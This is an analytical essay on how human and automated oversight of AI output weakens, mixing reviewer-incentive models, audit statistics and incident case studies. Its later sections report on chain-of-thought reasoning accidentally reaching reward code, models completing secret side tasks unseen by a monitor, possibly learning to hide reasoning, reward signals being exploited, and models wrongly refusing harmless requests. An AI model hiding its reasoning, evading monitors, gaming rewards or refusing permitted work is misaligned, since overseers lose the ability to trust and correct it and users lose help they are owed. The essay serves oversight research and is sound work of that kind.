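Suppose the insurer pays a nurse a bonus for every file that turns out to be right. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, a nurse who reads nothing still earns the bonus on 98% of files, and perfect reading would add only the other 2%. If reading a file carefully takes $5 worth of effort, the bonus must be at least $250 per correct file to make the effort worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.2%, it must be at least $2,500. The necessary bonus is inversely proportional to the error rate, while the loss that the nurse could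 prevent is directly proportional to it.

At the 2% error rate, the insurer would pay $5 for a check that prevents an average loss of $20, but it would not pay $250. It may therefore give up a worthwhile check only because it cannot verify that the nurse did the work.

Spot checks on ordinary files do not solve this, since a nurse who reads nothing will pass nearly all of them. More elaborate bonus schemes might help a little. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the necessary pay rises at least with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, this minimum grows by about 60% when the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, compared with a tenfold rise for simple bonuses. It grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The proofs assume that pay cannot be negative, so they do not cover an employer who could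 fine a nurse thousands of dollars for each missed error.

The employer can escape the paradox by paying for corrected errors instead of overall accuracy. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a small share of the files and paying a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If one file in twenty contains a planted error and the bonus is $100, the nurse earns an average of $5 a file for reading carefully, however good the model is.

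Without such a scheme, a company has less attractive options. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, lists three: delaying the AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reached a similar conclusion with an earlier model, in which employers must weigh the quality of the AI against the human effort it discourages.

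These results are theoretical and assume that workers respond only to pay and effort. A nurse may read carefully, regardless of any bonus, to avoid sending a frail patient home too early. The proofs leave out professional norms, so they cannot support the claim in Wharton's summary that such norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The models are most convincing for piecework such as labelling data, where workers are anonymous and never meet anyone their mistakes affect. For nurses, the models identify a pressure but do not show how strong it is.

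### How standards slip without a decision

Many organisations cut back on checking without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can happen in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers found this damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, studied it and judged it acceptable. Later flights came back with more damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the seals could withstand it. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed on Challenger and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven crew members.

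Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, when people come to treat a departure from the original standard as normal because nothing bad has followed from it. She found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, but the standard had moved a little with each flight. At the insurer, a nurse might skip the hospital's notes during one busy week and hear of no complaints. After a few such weeks, the team regards this as the normal way to review a file and new colleagues learn to do the same.

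In a 1997 paper, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained the pressures on organisations by describing work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy and staff find easier methods to avoid exhaustion, and both move work towards the accident boundary. People feel the costs and the workload every day, but they usually learn where the accident boundary is only after crossing it.

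One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked that they were closed had gone to the bridge, under pressure to leave on time. The captain could not see the doors and assumed they were shut because nobody had reported a problem. Captains had asked the company for a warning light, but managers had refused. Most of these people had some reason to think that someone else was dealing with the problem.

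An organisation can cut back on checking AI output in small steps. A manager shortens the time allowed for reviewing each file, and the software team adds a button for approving drafts in batches. The legal department still tells regulators that a nurse reviews every decision. Each change makes sense to the people who make it, as long as they believe the other safeguards are working.

Both accounts have a weakness as predictions, because Vaughan and Rasmussen reasoned backwards from disasters. Organisations also relax their standards because they have learned that a precaution was unnecessary, and these cases get less attention because no accident follows. A long run of good results is evidence that a system is safe, but it is misleading when the organisation would have seen the same results even if the system were unsafe, as the insurer does when patients do not appeal.

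### Three times the code, about as many comments

Open-source software is one of the few fields where researchers can measure how review has changed, because projects keep public records of who reviewed what. Bodkin and colleagues compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were in common use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. They covered AI projects in 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that others can examine and comment on before the project adopts it.

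The median amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Only 17% of pull requests had traces of AI use by the end, but this is a minimum, since contributors can use AI without leaving traces.

The two trends nearly cancel out. If a contributor submits 2.8 times as much code and each line gets 36% to 46% as many comments, that contributor's work receives about 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before. This estimate is rough because it combines a median for individual contributors with an average over all changes. But it suggests that reviewers are writing about as many comments as they used to, spread over nearly three times as much code, rather than becoming lazier, as one would expect from Naito's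 limit on reviewers' time.

Other figures are more reassuring. Throughout the period, at least one other person formally reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor. That suggests the gap comes from a small number of very active contributors whose changes get less review. For most people, using AI did not make a formal review less likely.

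Review was much less common for the 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these changes, down from about 50% in early 2024. Part of this drop comes from a change in which projects were active, because the median review rate was 40% in projects active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues picked these accounts for their volume, so some may not use AI.

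Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. AI tools tend to write long code with many routine lines, which a reviewer could read carefully and have little to say about. Automatic checkers may now catch the small faults that people used to point out. Only 20% to 26% of ordinary changes received any comments on specific lines, so the figures describe a minority of reviews. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems right. The data do not include the number of faults that reviewers missed, and volunteers on public projects work under different pressures from staff inside AI companies.

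### When less checking is justified

Keeping a person in every decision can also waste people's time. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports on a study of several hundred radiologists by Alex Moehring of Purdue University and collaborators. The AI alone outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, but those who could use it did no better on average than those who could not. They gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked that they and the AI were often judging from the same information. Moehring suggests that fully automating decisions where the AI is highly confident, and giving people the harder cases, may work better than having people nominally review everything.

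Deming's rule supports this, provided the organisation can tell easy cases from hard ones. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time overall, but only 0.1% on nine tenths of the files and about 19% on the rest. At $5 a check and $1,000 an error, the insurer should read every file in the difficult group and none in the easy group, which would cut checking by 90%. Bastani and Cachon's paradox also becomes less severe, because the nurses now read files in which errors are common enough to make attention worthwhile. But this works only if the sorting is reliable, and a model that is confidently wrong about patients who live alone would put them in the easy group.

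A trial called MASAI tested this kind of sorting in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or an AI-supported procedure. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

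The radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 compared with 109,692). They still found more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, according to results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. The share of women called back for a false alarm was almost the same, at 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the other.

Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not show that the procedure is safe. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed. In January 2026 the team reported in *The Lancet* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65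 to 1.18). The team had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, and the result met that standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, and a small increase remains possible.

This is strong evidence for cutting one kind of check. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the women explain the result, and the outcome did not depend on the radiologists' or the software's assessments of their own accuracy. However, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test removing people altogether. It also does not show that a clinic could drop the second reader without using AI, because the software's marks may have helped the remaining reader. The trial used one AI system in one part of Sweden, with radiologists who had learned to read mammograms without it. A clinic that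 changes its software or trains new radiologists to work with AI from the start would need to keep counting interval cancers.

The insurer could run a similar trial by randomly assigning files to full or reduced review and comparing what happens to the patients, but the outcomes would be harder to track. A missed breast cancer usually grows until a doctor finds it, and Swedish health records connect the diagnosis to the earlier screening. A patient who goes home a week too early and falls on the stairs may be treated at a different hospital, with nothing in the file to connect the fall to the refusal. The insurer would have to contact a random sample of refused patients, including those who never complained, and have clinicians who had not seen the model's recommendation judge each case.

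## What goes unseen once checking stops

When a nurse at the invented insurer overturns a bad draft, one patient gets the right decision and the insurer learns of another error by its model. If the insurer ends the review, patients are worse off immediately. The insurer also stops learning about these errors, but that takes longer to cause trouble because the monthly reports will look better.

The number of errors an organisation records is

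recorded errors = outputs × error rate × share reviewed × detection rate.

A drop in recorded errors can therefore come from a better model, less review or less careful review. In the first insurer example, monthly corrections fell by 96% while the true error rate only halved. Dividing corrections by the number of files the nurses read closes much of the gap between those two figures. The nurses corrected 2.8% of the files they read at first and 1% a year later, a drop of 64%. The rest of the gap comes from the fall in their detection rate from 70% to 50%, which does not appear in the insurer's records.

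An organisation can estimate its detection rate by planting known errors, or by having two people review the same files separately. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 40%. If the second reviewer's 24 errors are also 40% of all errors, the total is 60. The two lists contain 42 different errors, so both reviewers missed about 18.

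This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Anthropic could measure the shortfall in its experiment with planted commands because it knew the true total. The human testers stopped 143 commands, the AI classifier blocked 937, and 137 were caught by both. Those numbers give an estimate of about 978 dangerous commands, 35 of which both had missed. There were actually 1,053, 110 of which both had missed.

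### How many checks it takes to find a fault

Suppose a share p of outputs contains a certain fault, and an auditor draws n outputs at random from a much larger number. Each draw has a probability of 1 − p of being free of the fault, so the chance of drawing at least one faulty output is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Often the auditor finds nothing and wants to know how reassuring that is. The usual approach is to look for the fault rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

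p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, an auditor who finds no faults in n checks can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. After a hundred clean files, the insurer's error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 3,000 wrong decisions among 100,000 a month.

Both formulas assume that the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a share d, p × d replaces p. The chance of finding at least one fault becomes 1 − (1 − p × d)^n, and finding none shows only that the fault rate is below about 3/(n × d). If an auditor who catches one fault in five finds none in a hundred files, the fault rate could be almost 15%.

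The number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault rises quickly as faults become rarer:

| Share of outputs with the fault | Auditor recognises every fault | Auditor recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | 186 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 15,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 150,000 |

An organisation can thus find common faults cheaply, even with mediocre auditors, as long as it checks at all.

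### Reasoning that the scoring software should not have seen

One fault of this kind affected the training of several Anthropic models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. Developers read it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful, so they try to keep it from affecting the reward signal. A model that is scored lower for writing that it is about to cheat may learn to cheat without saying so. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document that accompanies the model's release, clarifying that the company had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

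Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that this practice had failed for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Because of a technical error, the code that computed the reward had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes, each of which is one scored attempt at a task. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The AI commentator thezvi reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that it also affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7.

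A random sample of 100 Mythos Preview episodes would have had a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode. If reviewers had recognised the problem in only one in five affected episodes, they would still have had about an 80% chance of finding it. At five minutes per episode, the check would have taken a little over eight hours.

This assumes that the reviewers looked at what the reward code received. Anthropic also examined the simulated tasks before training for flaws that would let a model earn a high score dishonestly, fixed many problems, and monitored the model's episodes during training. When Anthropic tested a key component of this monitoring on realistic examples of such dishonest tricks, the component detected about 90% of them reliably enough to count as a severe issue. But those checks were for flawed tasks and bad behaviour by the model, and this fault lay in the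 data that one piece of software passed to another. A check can detect 90% of one kind of fault and almost none of another, in which case checking a larger sample does not help. Reviewers also have to know what the reward code is supposed to receive, which is the kind of understanding that Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to test.

Where reviewers draw their sample also matters. A hundred programming episodes would not have contained the error, because it affected only three other areas. But if the error affected every episode in a faulty environment, reviewers could have found it by reading one episode from each environment.

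Human review is too slow to find rarer faults. A separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning to the reward code in fewer than one episode in 10,000. Even at one in 10,000, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 random episodes, or work for 2,500 hours, to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. A program can test for the error much faster by changing only the reasoning text and recomputing the score. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code has access to the reasoning.

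OpenAI discovered a similar accident when it built an automatic detector and ran it on its past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. At Anthropic, the problem shrank but did not disappear. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, reports accidental exposure in roughly 0.1% of episodes.

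### Whether the exposure changed the models

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. One reason to doubt a large effect is that in the three affected areas, the score mostly depends on whether the model completed the task. A program can check a spreadsheet without using the model's reasoning. However, Anthropic says that in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which predict what people would prefer. A preference model could easily give a lower score to an answer if the reasoning mentions taking a shortcut.

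It is unclear whether the training error caused Mythos Preview's higher success rate in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the runs with long written reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Opus 4.6 had the same error in its training, but thezvi gives its success rate as 0% to 1.5%, so the error alone probably does not explain the rise. Mythos Preview is also much more capable in general. To isolate the effect of the error, Anthropic would have to train the model again without it.

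OpenAI repeated the training for one of the affected models, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no change in its measure of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the grader that saw the reasoning had scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI also found that letting the grader see the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the scores. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the work, considered this moderately strong evidence against serious damage. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

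The other 20% comes from effects too rare for those tests to pick up. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and gets a lower score only in those. That is 15 episodes in every million, so by the rule of three, someone would have to read about 200,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one. During training, the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while still having it, and the overall monitoring score would hardly change. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that OpenAI's accident had suppressed such statements, and that other influences on the reasoning could easily matter more.

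Even at 3%, this would be a serious error, because it damages the evidence developers use to find other errors. Once a model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning, every later reading of that reasoning is less informative, whereas a wrong insurance decision harms one patient. Anthropic judged that this and other mistakes in its processes posed no significant safety risk for Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same level of care would not be enough for more capable models.

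Anthropic has since disclosed more mistakes in its August 2026 risk report. According to thezvi's summary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company discusses the exposed reasoning again and adds other cases, including one of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A longer list of known mistakes can mean that a company has become more careless or that it has started looking harder for them, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

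### Refusals whose outcome nobody sees

Anthropic could at least go back to its training records and find the affected episodes. A bank has no such record of the loans it wrongly refused, because it only learns whether customers repay when it lends to them.

Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper. A label is the outcome recorded for a case in a dataset, and here the decision determines which cases get one. One of their examples was bail in American courts, where the court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases that person.

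Suppose a bank's model approves 7,000 of 10,000 loan applications and 210 of those customers default. The bank can truthfully report that 97% of its approved customers repaid. Its records would look the same whether 300 or 2,700 of the 3,000 people it refused would have repaid. The only errors the bank sees are loans it should not have made, so staff who adjust the model in response to losses will tend to make it stricter, and will not see the good customers they lose by doing so.

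Lakkaraju and colleagues worked around part of the problem by using differences between judges. If courts assign cases roughly at random, a lenient judge will release some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed. Their later behavior is evidence about the strict judge's decisions. The method provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail, and it depends on having many decision makers who disagree. A bank that replaces forty loan officers with one model, applied uniformly, loses that source of evidence.

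The bank can get the missing evidence by approving some of the refused applications at random, but it has to accept the defaults that result. Suppose it lends to 200 of the 3,000 people, and 150 repay while 50 default. It can then estimate that between 69% and 81% of the whole group would have repaid. Whether the refusals were mistakes depends on how much the bank gains from a repaid loan and loses on a default. If one default costs as much as four repaid loans earn, lending is profitable only when more than 80% of customers repay, so refusing the whole group was probably right.

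An insurer learns less from a random approval. A patient who gets another week of rehabilitation and goes home safely might have been just as safe without it, so clinicians would still have to judge the case.

AI assistants can also refuse harmless requests, and the people they refuse may rephrase the question or give up without complaining. Because complaints are an unreliable guide to these refusals, Anthropic tests its models on requests that touch on sensitive subjects but that a model should answer, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. It reports that Opus 4.8 wrongly refused 0.36% of these requests when developers accessed it directly and 0.49% in the company's own chat application.

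Averages like these can hide a group that fares much worse. thezvi reports that Opus 4.7 wrongly refused 0.28% of such requests overall but only 0.05% in English. If the seven languages were weighted equally, the other six would average about 0.32%, roughly six times the English rate. English-speaking staff who tried the model would hardly notice the problem.

The results also depend on the grader. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced the AI model that grades these tests with a newer one. In a companion test on harmful requests, the old grader had tended to give very high or very low scores, so it may have rated moderate violations as harmless. A stricter grader can make a model appear to get worse when it is only catching more of the violations. Anthropic therefore warned that its new scores for older models may differ from those it published earlier.

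### Quality that falls without notice

An audit also goes out of date, because the system can change after the auditors leave. In August 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic investigated, and in September it publicly traced the complaints to three separate faults in how it ran its models.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, introduced the same day, could exclude the most probable next word when a model generated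 text. Anthropic corrected the faults in stages between 2 September and mid-September, so the first lasted about six weeks on some platforms.

Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users were reporting. The company explained that Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so its final answer to a test question could still be right. It added that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where something had gone wrong, and that the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look inconsistent.

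Sampling error alone could have hidden the first fault. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and half of the misrouted requests fail. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score falls by about 0.3 percentage points. A test of 500 questions has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, Anthropic would have needed to ask well over 200,000 questions before the change and as many after it. Under the same assumptions, the score would have fallen by more than 6 points during the worst hour. A test of a thousand questions would probably have revealed that, but only if it had run during that hour on the servers customers were using.

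The same thing happened again in spring 2026 with Claude Code. In April, Anthropic published an account that again named three changes. On 4 March it had reduced how much the model reasoned by default before answering, to make it faster, and it reversed this on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March it made a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour or more. A bug cleared it again at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April. On 16 April the company added an instruction to write less, which also made the model worse at programming, and removed it on 20 April.

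The first change is only partly an example of quality drift, since Anthropic meant to trade some quality for speed and misjudged what users wanted. The forgetfulness bug fits the definition better. It got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and the company's own use of the product, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for a while. The instruction to write less also passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a broader set of tests during its investigation.

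Both times, users noticed problems before the company's tests detected them. They used the same tool on similar work every day, so they could compare it with the week before, and they could compare notes in public. Complaints are still a poor measure of quality, because some users always complain and people notice more flaws in a tool as its novelty wears off. Anthropic said it had trouble at first telling the spring reports from ordinary variation in feedback. The published accounts are also the company's own, and outsiders cannot check whether they cover everything that users noticed.

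### How errors surface without internal checks

When an organisation stops checking AI output, it depends on outsiders who can recognise an error, have a reason to report it and can get others to listen. Programmers noticed Claude's decline because bad code causes them trouble within hours. A patient who asks an insurer for one extra week of rehabilitation has nothing to compare the answer with, and no customer could have noticed that Anthropic's reward code was reading a model's reasoning.

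Courts meet these conditions unusually well, because a citation takes minutes to look up, the opposing side gains from exposing a false one, and judges publish their rulings. In 2023, a plaintiff's lawyers in a New York lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases and told the judge, who fined the plaintiff's lawyers and their firm $5,000. The researcher Damien Charlotin collects rulings in cases like this in a public database, which had 979 cases by 1 March 2026, according to Haber's *The Invisible Ripple Effect*.

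That count does not give the error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers have written with AI or how many false citations went unchallenged. The number can rise because lawyers use AI more, or because judges and opponents have learned to look for its mistakes. It also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove, since an invented case is much easier to expose than a subtle misdescription of a real one.

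Haber, a legal scholar, argues that many fabrications escape these checks and gain authority each time someone reuses them. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on non-existent cases, apparently because one side's lawyer had drafted it. An appeals court threw the order out in 2025, after the other side pointed out the problem. Haber also describes a White House health report from May 2025 that cited made-up sources. The government first called these formatting issues, then issued a revised version. PLOS ONE, a scientific journal, retracted an article with 18 references that nobody could verify. These cases show that false citations can get past judges, officials and scientific reviewers, but since somebody eventually caught all of these errors, they don't show how many others are still in circulation.

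Errors can stay hidden for much longer when the people they harm have no access to the evidence. From 1999, the British Post Office kept its branch accounts on a computer system called Horizon. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of the branches, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money. Managers and courts trusted Horizon's output as many people now trust an AI system's, though Horizon was not AI. When a software fault made money appear to be missing, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster repay it, and often prosecuted. British courts convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon data.

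The sub-postmasters noticed the errors immediately, since they were the ones who had to pay. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, called the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000, followed its instructions and watched the figure double. Many others reported that the helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems. Because each case seemed isolated, the reports counted for little, though together they would have been strong evidence. Courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

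The official inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". At least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal. Fujitsu's engineers had investigated and recorded faults in Horizon for years, but what they knew did not reach the courts convicting people.

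The errors became public because the sub-postmasters found one another. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them in 2009, and that year Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, helped found a campaign group. 555 people sued the Post Office together, which gave them enough money and legal power to obtain Fujitsu's internal records of known errors. In December 2019, twenty years after Horizon was introduced, a High Court judge ruled that bugs in the system could cause the shortfalls that the Post Office had blamed on its sub-postmasters.

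## How uncaught errors get into the next model

Developers train AI models partly on the output of earlier models, so an error that nobody corrects can outlast the model that made it. Horizon's bugs did harm for twenty years, but they stayed in Horizon because new accounting software isn't trained on the false shortfalls an older system reported.

At the hypothetical insurer, wrong decisions rose from 1,200 to 1,900 of the 100,000 it stored each month because people checked less, even though its model had improved. A new model trained on the later records would therefore learn from worse examples.

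The effect of those examples depends on how the errors are distributed, because training tends to average out scattered mistakes and keep consistent ones. If the 1,900 errors are scattered at random, the training data contains about 52 correct decisions for every wrong one, and the new model will mostly learn the correct pattern. But if they all concern the same group of 2,500 patients who live alone, 76% of the examples of that kind are wrong, and the model will learn to refuse such patients.

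### Text that later models read

In 2025, while testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes mentioned a chicken producer called Jones Foods. In one test that set the model up to reason in a particular format, someone asked it how it was, and it first listed its goals, including dismissing concerns about animal welfare and putting Jones Foods' interests first. Jones Foods came from a fictional scenario in an earlier Anthropic experiment, and about 150,000 published transcripts of that experiment had ended up in Opus 4's pretraining text. The transcripts didn't include the instructions that explained the fiction, so the model learned to make up those instructions.

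Anthropic removed most of the habit by training the model on the same prompts with answers based on the behaviour of an older model that the transcripts had not influenced. Small experiments suggested that the transcripts had not changed Opus 4's behaviour more widely, but the company could no longer rely on tests related to the original experiment. It now adds a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters, to the transcripts it publishes so developers can find them and exclude them from future training text.

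A canary string only helps if the publisher knows that a model wrote the text and is willing to mark it. Most machine-written text on the web has no such mark. This is a bigger problem for languages with few speakers, because they have little other text online. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that machine translations make up much of the web text in these languages. Its limited investigation suggested that many were translated from low-quality English pages, probably written to earn advertising money.

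Developers often turn to Wikipedia for text in such languages, but it has the same problem. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes well-meaning contributors who add machine-translated pages without knowing enough to check them. The pages stay online uncorrected, and developers use them to train language tools. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) cites evidence from the Arabic editions that models trained on articles that bots wrote or contributors translated from templates perform worse than models trained on articles written by people. Template articles are also repetitive, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop in performance came from mistranslation.

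Automatic filters catch only some of this. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) applied two filters to every available edition except the English one, removing text in the wrong script and duplicates. But a fluent mistranslation that appears once, in the right script, would pass both. To find it, someone who knows the language has to compare the page with the original. Wikipedia's editors sometimes do this. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles*, they restricted several paid translators after finding that AI had swapped sources and added unsourced sentences. Editions with only a few active editors can't rely on this kind of checking.

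### How one personality spread goblins

Developers choose fine-tuning examples more carefully than pretraining text, but errors get into those examples too. The best-documented case is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

The first signs came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

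With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed an even bigger rise, and OpenAI investigated again. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, called Nerdy, had instructions to be playful and to delight in the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

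The instructions explained some of the playfulness, but not why the habit grew from one release to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its AI coding tool, to compare the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher, which meant OpenAI had been unknowingly rewarding the model for mentioning goblins and other creatures.

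OpenAI applied this reward only to answers in the Nerdy style, but during training the creature words became more common in other answers too, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic, and the model produces the tic more often. Developers then reuse the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which makes the tic even more likely.

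In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

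When employees saw this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to stop it. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans talk of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The underlying model still has the habit, and OpenAI published a command for users who want the goblins back.

OpenAI's account shows that the habit reached a successor that never had the personality behind it, but not how much of this came from the recycled answers. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have acted on it directly. OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the creature examples to separate the two effects, and it reports no such test.

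The spread to other personalities may also have been slow to reach users. According to the blog post *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), mentions of "goblin" rose about fortyfold in the Nerdy personality from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 but fell by 3.2% in the default one. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal rise OpenAI saw during training, unless later training or a different mix of conversations hid the rise in the finished product. The increase in GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit spread.

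People traced the habit because it was conspicuous. A goblin in an answer about a software bug looks odd to anyone, and a program can count the word in millions of answers. Even so, OpenAI says that no failing test revealed the problem, and about four months passed between the first count and the fix. The filter also needed human judgement, since most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

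If the reward had instead favoured answers that left out an inconvenient warning, those answers would have looked normal, with no odd word to search for. The insurer's wrong refusals also look normal, because they differ from correct ones only by a fact that the file doesn't mention.

### Training on what people approve

OpenAI's staff wanted fewer goblins once they noticed them, but errors are harder to remove when the people who supply the feedback like the flawed output. That is the danger in the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which training rewards whatever tired reviewers approve. This can happen whenever what reviewers approve differs from what is correct, and the reviewer then becomes "the exploitable part of the reward channel".

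Reviewers' tiredness alone could make training favour a less accurate model. Suppose one version of the insurer's model writes long, careful drafts and gets 2% of them wrong, while another writes smooth, short drafts and gets 4% wrong. The nurses send back 1% of the long drafts just because they are tedious to read. If the nurses catch 70% of the errors, they approve 97.6% of the long drafts and 97.2% of the short ones, so training on approvals favours the more accurate version. If they catch only 5%, like Anthropic's testers late in a session, they approve 98.9% of the long drafts and 99.8% of the short ones, so training favours the version that makes twice as many errors.

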